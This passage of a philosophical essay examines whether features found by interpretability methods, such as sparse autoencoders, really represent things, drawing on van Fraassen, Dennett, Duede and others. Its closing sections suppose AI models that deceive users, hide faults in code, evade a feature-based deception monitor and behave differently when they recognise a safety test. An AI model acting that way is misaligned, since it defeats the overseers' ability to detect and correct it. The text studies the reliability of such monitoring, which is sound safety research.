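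Kieval says that interpretability doesn't supply the missing step, because probes and activation patching are "directed at the wrong target". These methods can show that a network contains information about some property and uses it to make predictions. This explains the network, but it doesn't give people a representation from which they can validly draw conclusions about the world.

Kieval proposes that scientists can get some of the missing justification from the network's design. AlphaFold 2, for instance, includes the constraint that estimated distances between amino acids obey the triangle inequality, so the direct distance from A to C is never longer than the distance through B. Scientists who add such a constraint use what they know about the target to restrict what the network can learn. Kieval calls this *indirect characterization*. It gives them a reason to think that the network's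 internal representations track real structure, even if nobody can say exactly what those representations are about, though later evidence could defeat that reason. A general-purpose architecture gives them a weaker reason to think so.

The Alzheimer's study supports his claim about probes. Goodfire's researchers found what the classifier used, but they say this didn't tell them whether the result was about the disease. They had to look at another group of people, and they will also need biological experiments.

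The protein study fits less well. Simon and Zou interpreted f/939 using what biologists knew about proteins, noticed that it was active on an unlabelled protein, and inferred that this protein has a Nudix motif. This looks very much like characterization followed by surrogative inference, and the conclusion was correct. Kieval could point out that the justification came from the Swiss-Prot annotations and not from the SAE, but any model, including the one in the wind tunnel, needs some outside information to connect its parts with the world. So interpretability methods aren't necessarily aimed at the wrong target, and they can support conclusions about the world when researchers have enough independent labels to check what a feature tracks.

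The cases give little support to his proposal about architecture, though they don't refute it. ESM-2 is a transformer that processes amino acids much as a language model processes words. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of chess but no theory of good play. The Alzheimer's classifier did include some biological theory, because Prima Mente restricted it to regions of the genome where methylation differs between relevant cell types. But the features that mattered most concerned fragment length, so that theory didn't lead the researchers to their finding.

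Kieval says only that general-purpose architectures give *weaker* justification, and none of these studies compared the two kinds of design on the same problem. His claim gets better support from the network that recovered Newton's law of gravitation after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion, especially when compared with the general-purpose transformer that predicted orbits without finding the law.

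But a good design justifies confidence in the network as a whole. Simon and Zou couldn't use it to show that f/939 tracks the Nudix box rather than some neighbouring pattern, and Kieval accepts that the content of the representations may remain inaccessible. The justification also depends on the theory behind the design, which may be wrong. An engineer in 1800 would have had what seemed like an excellent reason to build in the conservation of caloric, a heat fluid that turned out not to exist.

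## What can interpretability claim if features are only useful descriptions?

If an engineer in 1800 had built caloric into a network, the network might still have predicted temperatures well, and that could be enough for an empiricist. Interpretability researchers could likewise use labels such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "deception" to predict and control a model without believing that its features stand for those things. Whether they would lose anything by doing this depends on what they want the labels for.

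### What van Fraassen asks us to believe

Van Fraassen set out constructive empiricism in *The Scientific Image* (1980). On this view, science aims only at empirically adequate theories, which are right about everything observable, including things nobody has observed yet. Accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate. Van Fraassen takes claims about electrons literally, as either true or false, but thinks science can succeed without getting them right. Some earlier empiricists instead treated such claims as a roundabout way of describing meter readings.

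The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* stresses that this is a view about the aim of science, not a rule about what people may believe. A physicist who believes in electrons isn't irrational, but science doesn't require her belief. Constructive empiricism therefore doesn't depend on Laudan's list. The entry advises constructive empiricists not to use the pessimistic induction at all, partly because van Fraassen doubts that induction exists.

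Accepting a theory also means committing to keep working within it, and acceptance comes in degrees. Partial acceptance suits sparse autoencoders. Nobody thinks that a dictionary accounting for 65% of the variance in a model's activations describes all of them correctly, but a researcher can accept it in part and use it to plan the next experiment.

Van Fraassen argues mainly from caution. Believing that a theory is empirically adequate is already risky, since nobody will ever make all the possible observations. Believing that the theory is also true adds risk, and no observation could count against this further belief without also counting against the theory's empirical adequacy. A realist might say that since we have already taken the first risk, we may as well take the second. Van Fraassen replies that no principle of reasoning says that accepting one risk justifies accepting a greater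 one.

Realists often answer that a true theory would explain more, or that the simplest theory is the most likely to be true. Van Fraassen regards explanatory power and simplicity as practical advantages, not evidence that a theory is true. Newton's theory explains the tides even though it is false. The encyclopedia also describes an experiment by Tania Lombrozo in which people explained a patient's symptoms by either one disease or two. Most chose two only when the pair was ten times as common as the single disease.

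Simplicity may be a better guide inside a network than in nature, because training might favour simple solutions. Researchers have to test whether it does. The trained network that drew the skull used far more patterns than it needed, which is evidence against the idea.

### Survivors and champions

Van Fraassen answered the no-miracles argument by comparing theories to species. Theories compete, and scientists drop the ones that fail, so it isn't surprising that the survivors succeed. The survivors capture real regularities among observable things, which a false theory can also do.

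In 1997 the philosopher Jarrett Leplin replied with the example of the Wimbledon finalists. The strict qualifying rounds explain why the finalists are all great players, but not why any one of them is great, which depends on her own abilities. Similarly, selection explains why the theories we have are successful, but not why a particular theory succeeds. Realists say it succeeds because it is true.

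Leplin is right that these are different questions, and the difference matters when researchers choose features. Suppose a researcher runs ten yes-or-no tests for deception on 1,000 features unrelated to deception. Each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so we should expect about one to do so. Selection fully explains why the researcher finds a feature with a perfect record, and that record is no reason to expect it to pass an eleventh test.

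If the feature then passes fifty new tests, selection can't explain its success, so something about the feature must. But an empiricist can say that this is only the fact that its activity regularly accompanies deception in cases like these. A realist will want to know why this regularity holds. Van Fraassen doesn't think science has to explain it, and Leplin's example doesn't show that the explanation would have to be truth.

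### What counts as observable inside a network?

Van Fraassen counts something as observable only if people could, in the right circumstances, perceive it without instruments. A distant planet is observable because someone close enough would see it, but a cell is not, because a microscope gives us only an image, which we need a theory to interpret. By this standard, a printout of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations is observable, but the electrical states of the chips that produced it are not.

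This seems too strict for networks. An activation is the result of arithmetic on known numbers, so a person with enough paper and time could work it out by hand. Dellsén also points out in *Expanding the Empirical Realm* that constructive empiricism needs a line between the observable and the unobservable but doesn't say exactly where it must fall. A constructive empiricist could consistently count as observable whatever reliable and widely available microscopes reveal.

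The line between observable and unobservable can also move. Paul Churchland imagined humanoids born with an electron microscope fixed over the left eye. Van Fraassen replied that if we accepted them as members of our community, whatever they could observe would become observable.

If we count activations as observable, we should probably count the effects of steering too. Van Fraassen is wary of claims about what would have happened, because their truth depends on what the speaker is holding fixed. For example, if Tom had lit the fuse, there might not have been an explosion, because Tom may be so careful that he would have disconnected it first. Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by running a network on the same prompt twice, with and without a feature, and comparing the results. An empiricist can therefore accept most of what people mean when they say that a model computes with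 a feature.

None of this settles whether a direction is a single unit or what it refers to. An empiricist can believe that the bridge and the activations exist and are correlated, and still suspend judgement about whether the feature refers to the bridge.

Dellsén raises a problem for constructive empiricism that also arises here. Scientists are always trying to extend their powers of observation. But if science aims only to be right about what is observable, extending those powers can turn a successful theory into a failure. For example, someone who counts only a network's answers as observable might think that Zhong and colleagues' second network adds by the Clock algorithm. This theory is right about every answer, but it is wrong once we count the activations as observable too, because the network uses the Pizza algorithm. It would be absurd to stop examining activations just to keep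 the theory successful.

Dellsén isn't sure that this objection succeeds, and a reply with the same main title, *Expanding the Empirical Realm* (2024), denies that it threatens constructive empiricism. Still, an empiricist who studies networks has good reason to count activations as data, because they may reveal a fault before it affects a network's answers.

### Between belief and disbelief

Some philosophers would have researchers claim even less. Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, describe machine learning as producing "naked predictions", meaning predictions without an account of what exists. They ask whether science needs more than prediction, and require any further aim to add something valuable that prediction doesn't provide. Most of the usual candidates, such as simplicity and efficiency, don't clearly meet that requirement. They defend realism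 in the end because they think understanding what the world is made of is valuable in itself.

They also imagine letting Newton study the internal states of a learning machine trained on astronomical data. He probably wouldn't find the inverse-square law. He might instead find numerical relationships that took hundreds of pages to print, which the machine could use but he couldn't. The network that predicted orbits without the law of gravity gives this guess some support. A Martian might be quite comfortable with these relationships, and Hooker and Hooker wonder whether they would then count as an interpretable theory.

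Even someone who cares only about prediction has a reason to prefer some labels to others. The label "the Golden Gate Bridge" led people to expect that the feature would respond to photographs of the bridge. Replacing that label with the serial number "34M/31164353" would lose that prediction.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, accepts that a network represents something, but only in the way a highly idealized model does. One of his examples is the lattice gas, where time moves in steps and fluid exists only at points on a grid. It reproduces the large-scale flow of real fluids, but anyone who took the grid literally would draw false conclusions about water. Duede thinks that a network's inputs and outputs stand for things in the world, but that we have no good reason to assign such meanings to the parts in between. On this view, a researcher could say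 that the Golden Gate feature helps Claude 3 Sonnet produce its answers, because that is a claim about the model, but could not say that the feature stands for a bridge.

Duede discusses a network that predicts formation enthalpy, the heat a compound absorbs or releases as it forms. Its developers noticed that its early layers grouped elements much as the periodic table does, and concluded that the network had learned some chemistry. Duede objects that they assumed from the start that the layers represent chemical facts.

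This is a strong objection to inferring meanings from tidy patterns. It is weaker against later experiments, such as the one where replacing "France" with "China" changed several of the model's answers together. Duede also argues that single units can't have fixed meanings because a slight change in training alters what all of them do. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that this is true of many directions, but some features reappeared in almost every run.

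In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan also compares networks to idealized models but draws a more generous conclusion. In 1971 Thomas Schelling modelled a city as a checkerboard whose residents move if too few of their neighbours are like them, and the board becomes segregated. No real city works this way, but Sullivan adopts James Nguyen's view that such a model represents cities if we have a key for turning facts about the board into true claims about them. Similarly, a colour negative can be as informative as the original photograph to someone who knows how to invert it. One claim the key gives us about cities is that even weak preferences for similar neighbours make a city susceptible to segregation.

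For our feature, the key would be a rule such as "when 34M/31164353 is strongly active, the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge". With it, a researcher can say that the feature represents the bridge, even if the model's representation looks nothing like a bridge. But the researcher still has to show that the key is the right one, because a sufficiently complicated key could extract true claims from almost anything. Sullivan notes that the methods for finding keys are idealized, and that the right key may be unknown.

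Sullivan thinks that when the link between a network and the world is uncertain, the network usually shows only how things *could* be. This fits the Alzheimer's study well, since the features found there gave researchers a possibility to test by other means.

Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a different compromise. For Dennett, a pattern in some data is real if we can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. Suppose a feature is active on half of 1,000 passages. Recording this passage by passage takes 1,000 bits. If the label "about the Golden Gate Bridge" gives the right answer for 900 of them, we only need to record the 100 exceptions, which takes about

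$$1000\times\left(0.1\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.1}+0.9\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.9}\right)\approx 469 \text{ bits}$$

plus whatever it takes to state the label. The label captures a real pattern if this total is less than 1,000. "San Francisco landmarks" might save about as much by treating different passages as exceptions. Dennett would let both patterns be real, with no further fact about which one is correct.

On this view, a researcher can say that a feature is really there without claiming it is one of the network's basic units. However, the standard is too easy to meet, because features in random networks can also have accurate labels and so would count as real patterns. We can avoid this by also requiring a pattern in how the activity affects the model's output, which would exclude features the network doesn't use.

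Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing a network by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. The best division for controlling a model's output may not be the best one for detecting deception, and a full understanding may need several that draw the boundaries in different places. On this view, the thousands of interpretations found for XOR are less alarming. Researchers can call something a feature of the model relative to a purpose, and those with different purposes can disagree about the units without any of them being mistaken.

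Pluralism differs from empiricism because a pluralist can believe that several divisions are all real. A pluralist can still judge some features to be failures. If a feature for "starts with S" misses the word "short", it is a bad feature for anyone who wants to find such words.

### Can we trust a deception monitor in new conditions?

Suppose a company wants to catch its model deceiving people. It finds a feature labelled "deception" and raises an alarm whenever the feature's activity passes some threshold. In tests on 300 randomly chosen cases of a known kind of deception, the monitor catches every one. If it missed 1% of such cases, the chance of this result would be

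$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$$

The company can therefore be fairly confident that the monitor misses less than about 1% of cases of this kind. An empiricist can rely on this figure without any opinion about what the feature represents.

The figure doesn't apply to other kinds of deception. For example, the tests might have used short conversations, while the deployed model might spend days writing software and hide a fault in it.

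Constructive empiricism allows relying on the monitor here, because an empirically adequate theory has to be right about cases nobody has observed. The philosopher Gideon Rosen illustrates why with an archaeologist whose theory fits every Etruscan urn found so far. If science aimed only to fit past observations, she could guarantee success by destroying the last unexplored site. Similarly, a company could keep its monitor's perfect record by never testing it again. But aiming for theories that hold in new cases doesn't give us evidence that a given theory will.

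A realist seems to have a reason to expect success. The monitor worked because the feature represents deception, so it should keep working wherever the model deceives. But consider two hypotheses. On *D*, the feature represents deception in general. On *D′*, it represents only the kind of deception found in short conversations. Both predict the perfect test result *E* equally well, so

$$\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(D'\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(E\mid D')}\times\frac{P(D)}{P(D')} = \frac{P(D)}{P(D')}$$

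The tests don't change the relative odds of the competing descriptions. A realist who says that the feature is *really* a deception feature has chosen *D* without giving any evidence for it.

Even *D* wouldn't guarantee that the monitor works. Absorption makes it likely that the model represents some kinds of deception with other features. The model could also deceive someone without using the feature, just as Claude continued a passage in Spanish after researchers had exchanged its "Spanish" direction for "French". It is also unclear what a model would have to be doing to count as deceiving someone. Williams and colleagues ask whether current models have the mental states that lying and deceiving require. If they don't, the feature must track something else, such as false statements that help the model reach a goal, and this may not match deception in new cases.

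The company needs evidence about the mechanism. Hooker and Hooker point out that we can apply the law of gravity unchanged from our solar system to another one. The law specifies what matters, which is masses and distances. The label "deception" doesn't specify anything comparable. It would be much more useful to know how the model produces deceptive answers and why all of them have to involve this feature.

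Networks have an advantage over nature here, because their weights are fixed after training. The same calculation will run on new inputs, and researchers can study it in advance. They can check all 12,769 inputs to the modular addition network, but nobody can come close to checking a large language model for deception that exhaustively.

Evidence about the mechanism would justify more trust in the monitor, whether or not one is a realist. An empiricist who counts weights and activations as observable can use the same evidence to make the same predictions. Realism by itself therefore adds only a name for the reason to trust the monitor in new conditions. It may still encourage people to look for a mechanism, since someone who thinks the feature is merely a convenient label may see no point in looking.

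Dieks suggests another reason to look. An empiricist can say that a theory's success raises our confidence that it works, but many successful theories in physics work only under special circumstances. Newton's mechanics fails at speeds close to that of light, and physicists couldn't have learned this from its success with cannonballs. They needed a better theory to work out where Newton's would fail. The company has the same problem, because the monitor's past successes don't show where it stops working.

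Checking the method where the answer is known may not solve this problem. Dieks describes a similar proposal by the realist Mario Alai, who says we can trust instruments on things we can't see because we have checked them on things we can. In Dieks's example, X-ray images of large objects are reliable, so X-ray images of single atoms should be too. Dieks objects that interpreting the images of atoms requires quantum mechanics. Likewise, a monitor that detects staged lies in a small model may need a different interpretation in a larger model that deceives people in other ways.

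### Pragmatic interpretability

In late 2025 the same Google DeepMind team that had given SAEs a lower priority announced a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team was moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and towards problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well. It now measures its progress on *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks that stand in for a safety goal.

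Google DeepMind also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing more complicated ones only when these fail. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but they should set a time limit and use a proxy task to check whether they have found anything useful.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him, he thought that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be a real help if researchers combined it with other methods. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk about the new programme, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

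This resembles empiricism in practice, since researchers can use a feature or a probe because it works, without deciding whether it is real. But the programme is about how researchers should spend their time, so someone who firmly believes features are real could also support it. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) describes the hope behind such work, which is to quickly develop monitoring and control tools that help with problems like detecting hidden goals. Untested conditions matter most for these tools.

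In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger Yogesh finds the programme appealing but thinks it is an unstable compromise. In his view, researchers should try either to understand the machine or to improve the score. He also worries that a "verbalizer", a tool that puts a model's internal states into words, can hallucinate the thoughts people use it to monitor.

The choice doesn't seem this stark. Researchers who aimed for understanding were misled too, and comparisons with simple methods helped them see that their SAEs were less useful than they had thought. A good proxy task can expose a wrong explanation. But a proxy task is also a tested condition, so even after a high score, the company still doesn't know whether its monitor will work in conditions it hasn't tested.

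How much this matters depends on the result. Suppose researchers steer a model so that it no longer seems to recognise a safety test, and it then behaves badly. If steering in random directions doesn't have the same effect, they have probably found a problem, and they can start work on it without knowing exactly what the steering removed. If the model behaves well instead, the steering may only have stopped it from *mentioning* the test, as Nanda warned about a similar experiment. The researchers need to know what the direction does to rule this out before they can conclude that the model will also behave well in real use.
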